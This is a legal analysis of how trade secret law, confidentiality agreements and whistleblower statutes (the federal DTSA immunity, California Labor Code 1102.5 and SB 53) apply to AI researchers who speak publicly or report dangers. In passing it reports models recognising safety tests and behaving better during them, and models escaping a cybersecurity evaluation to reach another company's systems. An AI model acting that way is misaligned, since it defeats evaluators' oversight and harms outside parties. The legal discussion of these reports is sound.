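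Some scholars would resolve these doubts in the employee's favor. *Spill Your Trade Secrets* (2025) draws on research in economic sociology which found that, in complex and fast-moving fields, new ideas come from informal networks that cut across companies. The article concludes that trade secret protection in such fields should be narrow. AI seems to be one of them. The argument is stronger for research directions and failed experiments than for model weights, which nobody needs to share to discuss ideas.

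### What courts have required of xAI

Two suits by xAI show how far a developer must go to separate its secrets from its employees' skills. The first was against Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI accuses of copying files before a planned move to OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists breach of his confidentiality agreement as the first claim and misappropriation as the second. Five days after xAI filed it, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

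The order used the definition of confidential information in Li's agreement, so xAI did not have to distinguish its secrets from his skills at that stage. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, Li could not work on generative AI at any competitor or even discuss the subject with a competitor's staff. This was a severe restriction on an AI engineer, though it was temporary and covered only work and discussions with competitors. The order was also based on files that xAI said he had uploaded to his own system, rather than on what he knew.

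xAI did much worse in its second suit, which was against OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed it in February 2026, finding no facts to suggest that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that his slides covered training recipes, the sources of training problems, and which methods had worked best.

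In June she dismissed the new version for good in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work when hiring, and that a talk about reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily disclose a trade secret. It was unclear how much detail Li had given. The word "confidential" on the first slide didn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's engineers could reasonably have thought the information was merely sensitive.

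This reasoning helps former researchers somewhat, since it suggests that a topic isn't a secret merely because a company works on it, and that the level of detail matters. But Judge Lin was deciding what OpenAI knew, not whether Li had disclosed secrets, and in February she noted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. She also held that passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation. On that reading, a journalist who merely listens to a former researcher has not acquired anything unlawfully, but publishing the information is a separate act.

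Other courts have also asked for specifics. Federal courts have dismissed trade secret suits because the owner failed to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity", according to ALFA International's *Unfair Competition Lawsuits Test Your Full Game*. In practice, the owner has to separate the claimed secret from what skilled people in the field already know. In March 2026, xAI failed to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law would expose its trade secrets, but the judge criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

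A developer that sued a former researcher over an essay would face the same demand to identify the sentences that contained its secrets. It might also have to pay the researcher's legal fees if it sued in bad faith. In July 2026, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees from xAI, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith.

### Three former researchers who spoke publicly

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. He argued that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He acknowledged having worked at OpenAI but said he based the essays on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip".

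The first three sources roughly match what the law permits. The forecast extends public trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so a reader can retrace much of the reasoning without inside information. Gossip is riskier, because if an engineer at another company reveals a secret at a party, a listener who has reason to know that the engineer is breaching a duty can be liable for publishing it. A statement about sources proves nothing by itself, but a developer would have to show which passages came from somewhere else.

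Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, has said that he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. This admission is probably safe. Kokotajlo published a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, which is good evidence that forecasting is his own skill. The Restatement also lets employees keep their experience. The admission would matter more if the scenario gave a real company's unpublished figures.

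Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race toward AI that can improve itself. He did not mention his confidentiality obligations or his sources in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces at length in Turkish.

Most of Coxon's post is opinion. He comes closest to inside information when he writes that researchers have seen rapid progress for themselves, and that many executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they play down to the press. Neither claim would help a competitor build a model, so neither looks like a trade secret. A broad confidentiality agreement might still cover private conversations at work. But Anthropic would have had trouble complaining, because Evan Hubinger, who leads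 its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Anthropic therefore had less financial hold over him than OpenAI had over Kokotajlo. Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic. His warning was about the race between companies, and he could make it without describing any particular failure. He later repeated the warning in testimony.

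The freedom to speak from general skill belongs mainly to former employees. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote that he "never shared company IP", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If true, that would be a good answer to a trade secret claim, but it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's accusation that the three mishandled sensitive information, because such information need not be a trade secret.

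### Five invented statements

A hypothetical researcher signed an ordinary, broad confidentiality agreement with a California developer and has since left. She makes each of the following statements in public.

A former researcher who says "I think progress is too fast" is stating an opinion and reveals nothing about her former employer. Trade secret law doesn't cover the statement, and only a very unusual confidentiality agreement would forbid it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, KJZZ reports.

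A former researcher who says "I expect AI to do most AI research by 2029" is probably drawing on secret results, but nobody could work back from her forecast to any of them. The forecast counts as general skill because it can't be separated from the rest of her experience. She would weaken her position by adding "because of what our March training run showed", since that would disclose that the run had happened and gone well.

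A former researcher may say that models often learn to recognize safety tests and behave better during them. Researchers have published evidence of this, so the statement is general knowledge even if she first saw the behavior in unpublished experiments. The statement would be harder to defend if she named her former employer's unreleased model and gave the rate at which it recognized tests.

A former researcher who says "We spent six months on method Y and it didn't work" may be disclosing a trade secret, and probably is if Y is unpublished and competitors might try it. The statement describes the result of one company's experiment and could save a competitor six months. Her confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers it as well. Saying "I'm skeptical of method Y" is much safer, because people form such opinions for many reasons, although a competitor who knows where she worked may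 guess her reason.

If a former researcher says "The next model uses method X" and X isn't public, she is almost certainly disclosing a trade secret. The information is specific, current and useful to a competitor, and having it only in memory doesn't protect her. It isn't part of her general skill, because she could learn to train models equally well without knowing which method her employer had chosen for the next one. The classification stays the same even if X makes the model dangerous, so to disclose it safely she would need an immunity or a defense that takes account of the danger or of who receives the information.

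## The federal immunity for disclosures to government or a lawyer

Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under both federal and state trade secret law. It is the main protection against liability for American AI employees who need to reveal a trade secret, but it doesn't cover reports about a danger that breaks no law.

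### Origins of the immunity

Before 2016, an employee who took trade secrets to the government had weaker protection. The federal chapter on trade secrets made an exception for reporting a suspected violation, but only to a government body with lawful authority over that violation. Courts also recognized a limited privilege to disclose secrets on public policy grounds. Its scope varied from case to case, and some courts made whistleblowers show that they had handed over only relevant documents. That is difficult for someone who isn't a lawyer and may have to choose the documents in a hurry.

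Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a clearer rule in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, which he circulated in draft while Congress was considering the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). He explains the reasoning behind the immunity in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Government officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so an employee can disclose a secret to either with little risk that a competitor will learn it.

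The DTSA's main purpose was to help companies sue over stolen secrets. Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Charles Grassley, a Republican, added the immunity in the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2016. Grassley said he wanted to ensure that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft when responsibly exposing misconduct". The committee accepted the amendment by voice vote without objection, according to its report, which is quoted in *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Wilmoth, 2016). The act then passed the Senate by 87 votes to 0 and the House by 410 to 2, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026). Those votes were on the whole act, which business wanted, so the committee's vote is better evidence that the immunity itself was uncontroversial.

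The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, had supported the amendment because employers were threatening whistleblowers with counterclaims over trade secrets. It acknowledged that some employers had a legitimate concern, while others used trade secrets only as a pretext. Employers have continued to bring such claims, and it can be hard to tell the legitimate ones from the pretexts. In a case that reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, two women had complained to their employer about sexual harassment. One resigned and the other lost her job, and weeks later the company sued both for computer fraud and theft of trade secrets. One of them had altered work files in a way that earned her bonuses, though evidence shows she believed she was eligible for them.

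### What the statute requires

The immunity protects any "individual", which includes contractors, consultants and employees of other companies, such as an outside firm that tests a developer's models. The firm itself probably couldn't use the immunity, since a company isn't normally an individual in legal language.

The individual must make the disclosure "in confidence", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Using an agency's nonpublic reporting channel and marking the documents confidential would presumably be enough. She can disclose to a federal, state or local official "directly or indirectly", so her lawyer can deliver the information for her. Congress also dropped the requirement that the agency have authority over the violation, so she doesn't lose her immunity by choosing the wrong agency.

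The employee must make the disclosure "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She keeps the immunity even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The statute doesn't require the suspicion to be reasonable, though a judge might not believe that anyone held an absurd one. The violation can be of any law, including consumer protection or securities law.

A separate rule lets anyone include a trade secret in a complaint or another document in a lawsuit or other proceeding, as long as she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public file. The rule doesn't require a particular purpose, so it also helps an employee whose former employer has sued her. If the bonus formula Richard Brown disclosed in his suit against TGS had been a trade secret, the rule would have helped him only if he had filed it under seal.

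An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case. She must file any document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

Employers must include notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants. The duty applies to contracts made or updated after May 11, 2016, when the act became law, so it covers nearly every such agreement at today's AI developers.

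An employer that gives no notice can still sue, but it can't recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the DTSA from the employee it failed to notify. Suppose a developer proves that an engineer willfully and maliciously disclosed a secret, causing a $1 million loss. The developer could recover up to $3 million plus its legal fees if her contract included the notice, but only $1 million if it didn't, which would still ruin most engineers. The statute sets no other penalty, so a developer that never expects to sue its staff has little to lose by leaving the notice out.

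The statute does not protect anyone from liability for unlawfully accessing the material, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### When the immunity can end a lawsuit early

Judges have mostly been unwilling to decide immunity at the start of a case, so an employee who is immune can still spend years and a great deal of money proving it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts was the first court to consider the immunity, in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016). Timothy Loftus was a director of disability benefits at Unum, an insurer where he had worked since 1985. In September 2016 Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags, some of them full of documents. He also took his company laptop, which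 he returned in October. He gave the documents to his lawyer, who refused to return them.

Unum sued for misappropriation and for conversion, the civil claim for wrongfully taking or keeping someone's property. Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that he was immune, but the judge refused. The judge did not yet know which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus also had not filed a whistleblower suit, and the judge found it unclear what violation he suspected.

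The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day and destroy their copies. They could not give the documents to anyone else without permission, and they had to state under oath whether anyone else already had them. The judge based the order only on the conversion claim. The judge issued it partly because the files might contain customers' medical records, which the judge thought "should not be held hostage to an unfiled lawsuit". An AI developer would have more trouble making that argument about a report on a model's capabilities.

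Menell strongly criticized the decision. He argued that Congress had granted immunity from being sued, as the Supreme Court uses the term for government officials, rather than a defense that an employee proves at the end of a long case. He thought an employee should only have to swear that she had disclosed the documents in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a violation. The company would then need concrete evidence to the contrary. He also pointed out that most whistleblower cases begin before anyone has filed a suit. Under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government, the complaint stays sealed while officials investigate. Making Loftus reveal who had the documents could alert Unum to an investigation it wasn't supposed to know about.

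Menell is right about the practical harm, because an immunity that takes two years to establish won't reassure many employees. His reading of the statute is less certain. Under the text, a person shall not be "held" liable, which may mean only that the court must eventually rule for her. Officials who claim immunity also have to raise it as a defense. His proposed rule would also be hard on honest employers, because usually only the employee and her lawyer know where the documents have gone before discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence. The rule wouldn't have fully protected Loftus either, because conversion isn't a trade secret claim and Unum could have sued for its documents in state court.

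*Immunity Granted for First Time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes, 2018) reports that a court first granted the immunity in March 2018, in *Christian v. Lannett*. A dismissed manager sued Lannett for discrimination, and the company counterclaimed that she had taken about 22,000 pages of confidential documents and disclosed trade secrets to her lawyer. She had taken the documents before the DTSA existed, so the federal claim depended on the later disclosure, which she had made under a court's discovery order. The judge ruled that the disclosure was immune. Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to give the secrets to anyone else, according to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018). Few whistleblowers will have a court order to rely on, so the ruling is a limited precedent.

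*How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Taylor and Stein, 2019), a guide for employers, draws a tactical lesson from the fact that Christian had gone to court before her employer did, whereas Loftus was defending himself against a complaint that Unum had written carefully. It notes the same problem in *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), where an employee said she had taken documents to report her company to California's contractor licensing board. The judge couldn't tell from the company's complaint what she had reported or whether she had done so in confidence, and let the suit continue.

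Suing first isn't a reliable solution, though. William Garcia had already sued his former employer, a firm that screens job applicants, for discrimination, and was a lead plaintiff in a separate suit over unpaid overtime. The company accused him of emailing confidential documents to himself a week before it fired him, and counterclaimed for misappropriation. Garcia replied that he had given the documents to his lawyers to pursue the overtime violations. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc.* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that it was too early to consider immunity, and repeated the Unum court's list of unanswered questions. Garcia also argued that his agreement lacked the required notice, but the judge said this would affect only damages and fees. The ruling meant the company's claims could go ahead, and left open whether Garcia would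 be immune once the evidence was in.

The best result for an employee so far came in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the power company FirstEnergy comply with financial reporting law. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files from a shared workspace. The companies say that he took 57 files and that Clearsulting had already fired him. He gave the files to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

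The judge dismissed both trade secret claims at the start of the case. Pircio's lawyer had written to Clearsulting that his client had shared the documents only with him and, through him, with government officials. The companies attached that letter to their complaint and alleged nothing that contradicted it. The judge agreed with the companies that immunity is a defense, but found that their own filing established it. The companies hoped discovery might reveal another purpose, but he rejected that as speculation.

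The companies also argued that the immunity covers only disclosing a secret, and that Pircio had acquired the files improperly by exceeding his permissions. The judge rejected this argument too, because a whistleblower would otherwise be immune for handing over a document but liable for obtaining it. Other courts may disagree. In Garcia's case, emailing documents to himself was enough to support a claim of improper acquisition.

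Courts now regularly treat the immunity as an affirmative defense, according to JD Supra's *2024 Trade Secret Update*. The employee therefore has to raise it and prove that she meets its conditions. She can win early if the company's complaint contains the necessary facts, but companies familiar with *Pircio* may avoid attaching a whistleblower's letter to the complaint.

If the complaint leaves those facts out, the employee can present them herself. The law firm Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better by filing an answer to Unum's complaint and then asking for judgment based on both documents. An employee could also request an early ruling based on sworn statements from herself and her lawyer. This is close to what Menell wanted, but the judge could still give the company time to look for evidence.

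All of these rulings come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges, and no decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the disagreements among them. Rulings on the immunity are scarce even though plaintiffs filed more than 1,500 trade secret suits in federal court in 2025, the most in a decade, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* (2026).

### Claims for breach of contract

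The immunity covers liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", but a company that sues an engineer for breaking her confidentiality agreement is relying on contract law. Read literally, the statute would let her escape a trade secret claim and still owe damages for breach of contract over the same disclosure. Companies can often bring both claims. According to Foley, a federal appeals court in *Metron Nutraceuticals v. Cook* allowed the owner of a secret to sue under Ohio's trade secret statute and for breach of contract.

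Suppose an engineer tells an agency that her company lied about completing a round of safety tests. The fact that it skipped the tests probably isn't a trade secret, so she has no trade secret liability to be immune from. The company could sue her only for breach of contract, and the immunity, read literally, may not help her there. Strangely, she could end up worse off than a colleague who reported something much more valuable to competitors, if the company sued him only for misappropriation.

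There are decent arguments for a broader reading that covers contract claims. According to Menell, Congress set out to stop the misuse of nondisclosure agreements to discourage reports of illegal activity, and a company that could sue under the agreement could still misuse it that way. Congress also made employers put notice of the immunity into contracts about "other confidential information", which would mislead employees if the employer could still sue them under the contract for the same disclosure. But Congress could easily have included contract claims in the statute and didn't. It also wrote that the immunity limits liability for other unlawful acts only where the statute expressly says so. A court that takes the words seriously would probably find the literal reading more natural.

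*Pircio* is the most useful ruling on the question, but it doesn't settle it. The judge held that Clearsulting could not sue Pircio in contract for conduct that the immunity protects. He relied partly on the statute and partly on Pircio's employment agreement, which incorporated section 1833(b). Clearsulting could still sue in state court over any other breach. In Garcia's case, the judge had earlier dismissed the first version of the trade secret claims but let the contract claim continue, so for a time the company was suing him only in contract. The 2020 opinion considers immunity only as a defense to the trade secret claims.

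An engineer's position may therefore depend on how her employer worded the notice. A statement that "nothing in this agreement" prevents confidential reports to the government would give her a good answer to a contract claim. A sentence that only repeats the statute would be less useful, because it would also repeat the statute's limit to "trade secret law." If the agreement contains neither, she could still argue that enforcing it would violate public policy, and cite the immunity as evidence that Congress approves of such reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes accept this kind of argument for legitimate whistleblowers, but an employee can't count on it in advance.

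### Mixed motives

Few whistleblowers have only one motive. An engineer may be frightened by a model and furious with the manager who overruled her. She may also hope for money, since a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. If "solely" excluded everyone with another motive, it would exclude many people who can be paid under other federal laws for coming forward.

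It makes more sense to separate the purpose of a disclosure from the person's reasons for making it. The engineer gives the agency a file so that it can investigate. Her anger helps explain why she does this, but it doesn't lead her to do anything else with the file. The *Pircio* court took roughly this view. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that Pircio's motives might not be pure, but the judge thought this made no difference when they hadn't accused Pircio of showing the documents to anyone else. The judge didn't have to decide what would happen if a company had evidence of a second purpose.

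Using the disclosed information for another purpose is riskier. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a federal court in Utah held that disclosures to a lawyer and the Justice Department about possible health care fraud were immune. But it refused to extend the immunity to claims that the whistleblower's side had also used the secrets to win patients and encourage malpractice suits. If an AI researcher sent an agency a training method and then used it at her next company, the immunity would likewise not cover her use of it there.

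It may be unclear whether the immunity covers an employee who is considering several legal claims. Loftus was thinking about suing for retaliation and wrongful termination as well as blowing the whistle, and the judge in his case wanted to know whether he had other plans for the documents. Menell believes that the immunity also covers a lawyer's work on a retaliation claim, which is consistent with the statute's separate provision for such suits. An employee who threatened to expose the secrets unless the company improved her severance pay would have a much weaker case, because she would be using them to bargain.

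### Recipients outside the immunity

The immunity depends heavily on who receives the disclosure. The following table assumes that the employee discloses a trade secret solely to report a suspected violation of law. Several of the answers follow from the statute's wording, and no reported ruling has addressed them.

| Recipient | Is she immune? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Yes, if in confidence | The statute names attorneys |
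| A state attorney general's office | Yes, if in confidence | It consists of state officials |
| A member of Congress in a private meeting | Probably | A member is a federal official |
| The same member in a televised hearing | Probably not | The disclosure isn't in confidence |
| A journalist | No | A journalist is neither an official nor a lawyer |
| The European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute | Almost certainly not | "Federal, State, or local" most naturally means American government |
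| An outside safety researcher | Probably not | A researcher isn't on the list, even if she promises confidentiality |

Menell's reasoning doesn't extend to journalists, who usually want to publish what they learn. The case for excluding foreign regulators and researchers is weaker. A British official may have a legal duty to keep secrets, and a researcher can sign a confidentiality agreement. But Congress chose a short list of recipients over a general test of trustworthiness. The list makes the law easier to follow, though it excludes some people who would keep the secret.

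The immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so an employee might try to reach an American agency through a researcher. This might work if the researcher only passed on a sealed envelope. It is less likely to work if the researcher reads the documents to assess the danger, because the employee has then disclosed them to someone who is not among the recipients the immunity covers. An employee who needs technical help can more safely ask her lawyer to arrange it, though no reported ruling settles how far the immunity would then extend to the expert.

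An engineer in San Francisco who suspects that her employer has violated European law can explain the evidence to an American lawyer, since the statute doesn't limit "law" to American law. But if the lawyer then sends the evidence to a regulator in Brussels, neither of them can safely rely on the immunity for that second disclosure.

### Immunity and dismissal

Since the immunity doesn't prevent dismissal, an employee fired for an immune disclosure needs another law that gives her a right to sue. The provision on retaliation suits only lets her use trade secrets as evidence in a suit she already has the right to bring. Pircio, for example, brought his own claims against Clearsulting under Ohio's whistleblower statute and public policy. The federal judge who had found him immune left those claims to the state courts.

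An employer can also give a reason for firing someone that the immunity doesn't address. Vertical Screen, Garcia's employer, said it fired him for violating its confidentiality policy by sending documents to his personal email, and Clearsulting gave unauthorized downloading as its reason. If an AI developer fired an engineer for copying an evaluation report, she would have to show under some other law that the real reason was her report to the government.

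### One disclosure, with and without a violation

An engineer at a California developer helps test whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model performs well enough to alarm her. Her managers conceal the result and go ahead with the release. She has ordinary access to the full evaluation report, including its secret test methods and scores, and sends it to the state attorney general's office through a confidential channel.

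In the first version of the story, the company has published a statement that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. A statute forbids false statements of this kind, as California's SB 53 does for certain statements by frontier developers. The engineer reports a suspected violation in confidence, and only to a state official. She is immune from liability under trade secret law for disclosing the report, including the methods. She stays immune even if the attorney general later concludes that the statement was misleading but lawful, because she only had to suspect a violation.

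If the developer sues her anyway, it will probably leave her confidential report out of its complaint or describe it vaguely. Her lawyer may then have to supply the facts and ask for an early ruling. The developer could also add a contract claim, and she would argue that the immunity or public policy defeats it. She would have a good case, particularly if her agreement promises that she may report violations to the government, but the contract claim is not certain to fail.

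In the second version, the company has published nothing about biological weapons. No law requires it to disclose the result or forbids it to release the model, and the engineer knows this. She sends the same report to the same office because she thinks people could die. She has no immunity because she isn't reporting a suspected violation of law. The company can sue her for disclosing the test methods, even though the danger is just as great and the official is just as able to keep the secret.

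She can reduce her risk by leaving out the methods and scores. The fact that the model failed a biological weapons test probably isn't a trade secret, so she might not need the immunity to report it, but her confidentiality agreement would still cover it. Without the methods and scores, the official would have less evidence and might not be able to tell whether the test was sound.

An engineer who isn't sure which version she is in should see a lawyer before she contacts the agency. If she suspects the concealment is illegal, she can give the lawyer the whole report in confidence to find out, and that disclosure is immune whatever the answer. The lawyer may notice a violation she missed, for instance if the company gave investors or a government customer a false account of the test. But if the lawyer convinces her that nobody has broken any law, she no longer suspects a violation, and the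 immunity wouldn't cover sending the report to the attorney general later.

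## American whistleblower laws and dangers that break no law

Most American laws against retaliation protect only reports that someone has broken the law, so a tester who warns an official about a lawful but dangerous model may have no claim if her company fires her. In 2025 California closed part of this gap for some employees of frontier developers, and a bill in Congress that has not passed would close more of it. Neither measure clearly protects an employee from a trade secret claim for disclosing a danger that breaks no law.

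### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, it bars employers from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section also protects testimony before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry.

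Some provisions particularly help safety staff. A tester is protected even if reporting problems is part of her job. The law also forbids her employer to punish her because it thinks she is about to report something, and forbids her next employer to punish her for an old report.

"Reasonable cause" is a stricter standard than the federal immunity's, which requires only suspicion. An engineer with a hunch that her company has broken consumer protection law could be immune from a trade secret claim for telling an official, but still lose her job for it. Section 1102.5 also doesn't list the employee's own lawyer as a recipient. Contractors do much of the testing at frontier developers, but the section doesn't cover them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

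### Trade secret information in section 1102.5

Subdivision (g) of the section contains an exception that matters a great deal to AI employees. The section does not apply to an employer's policies that protect the confidentiality of lawyer-client privilege, physician-patient privilege or "trade secret information", or to actions the employer takes against employees who violate that confidentiality.

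*Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, guidance from a California regulatory commission, adopts a broad reading under which a private-sector employee loses her protection whenever her report reveals a trade secret. The guidance dates from 2019 or earlier and doesn't bind courts.

A narrower reading depends on the word "violate". An engineer doesn't violate the confidentiality of a secret training method by describing it to a manager who already knows it. She could argue that a confidential report to an official doesn't violate it either, because the official keeps the secret and federal law gives her immunity for the disclosure. But giving a secret to an outsider without permission is normally a breach of confidentiality, and the federal immunity removes only the liability for that breach, so a cautious lawyer would plan for the broad reading.

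The broad reading produces an odd result. Suppose an engineer sends the state attorney general a full evaluation report, including secret test methods, to show that her company lied about the outcome. The company can't hold her liable under trade secret law, but under subdivision (g) it might be able to fire her for including the methods. She would be safer sending only the result and the company's false statement.

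California's trade secret statute may offer some help against a lawsuit. A separate state privilege shields statements in official proceedings from most civil claims. Section 3426.11 of the Civil Code, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), withdraws that privilege from someone who deliberately discloses a trade secret to a competitor. Legislators would have had little reason to single out competitors if the privilege never covered trade secrets, so disclosure to an official alone may still be privileged. At best, this defeats claims under state law, and the company could still sue under the federal statute.

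### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, but the list has probably grown since.

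The act's main whistleblower rule is section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. It protects a *covered employee* who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses either of two things, according to the enacted text at FindLaw:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency.

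The protection for reports of danger is the real change, because the employee doesn't need to identify a violation. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. Under the definitions, also at FindLaw, the risk has to meet several conditions:

- **Kind of conduct.** The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.
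- **Scale.** A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
- **Likelihood and cause.** There is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will materially contribute to that harm.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and some harm that a model causes in combination with other software.

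The threshold concerns harm that could happen, so an employee can report a danger before anyone has died. A tester who finds that a model gives expert help with a contagious pathogen should be able to meet it. A harder case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government, and they consider it unclear whether current law would protect her.

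This kind of conduct would fit SB 53 well, since the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack. The employee would have more difficulty with scale, because she would have to argue that a model capable of this escape might cause a billion dollars of damage in another one. That argument is reasonable, but she would be risking her job on whether a court agreed with her estimate.

She would also need to be a covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. LawAI notes that a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. An engineer who trains models and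 happens to see an alarming test result can't be sure she qualifies. The section also doesn't mention former employees, although many people speak only after they leave.

### Recipients, contracts and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list leaves out journalists, the public, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports. An employee can report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, but she has no clear protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

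An employee may use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. During the initial review, officials must keep the information and the caller's identity confidential, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft of the bill. This should help her show that she made the disclosure "in confidence", as the federal immunity requires. LawAI, however, criticizes the external channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality.

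The developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Some published commentary is out of date because it discusses the March 2025 draft, which mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this wording might not cover an individual nondisclosure agreement, and legislators later added contracts. They also lowered the threshold from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. Other changes narrowed the law. The final version leaves out contractors and unpaid advisers, whose inclusion in a draft the institute had praised, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

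SB 53's remedies are fairly strong. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief while the case continues must consider how the dismissal affects her colleagues' willingness to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend that relief. The judge can also award her legal fees if she wins. The fixed penalty is weak by comparison. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law.

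Section 1107.1 doesn't mention trade secrets. Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 limits only that section, so a developer shouldn't be able to use it to justify firing a covered employee for a report that section 1107.1 protects. But section 1107.1 gives her no immunity from a trade secret claim, and the federal immunity doesn't apply either if she reports a catastrophic danger without suspecting a violation.

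A tester might send the attorney general a secret evaluation report showing that a model can help build a biological weapon, even though her company has broken no law. If she is a covered employee, the company can't legally fire her for it or enforce a contract that forbids it. It might still sue her for disclosing the test methods. She could argue that the suit is itself retaliation, which section 1107.1 forbids. That would be a good defense against a claim under California law, but a state statute can't easily defeat a claim under a federal one.

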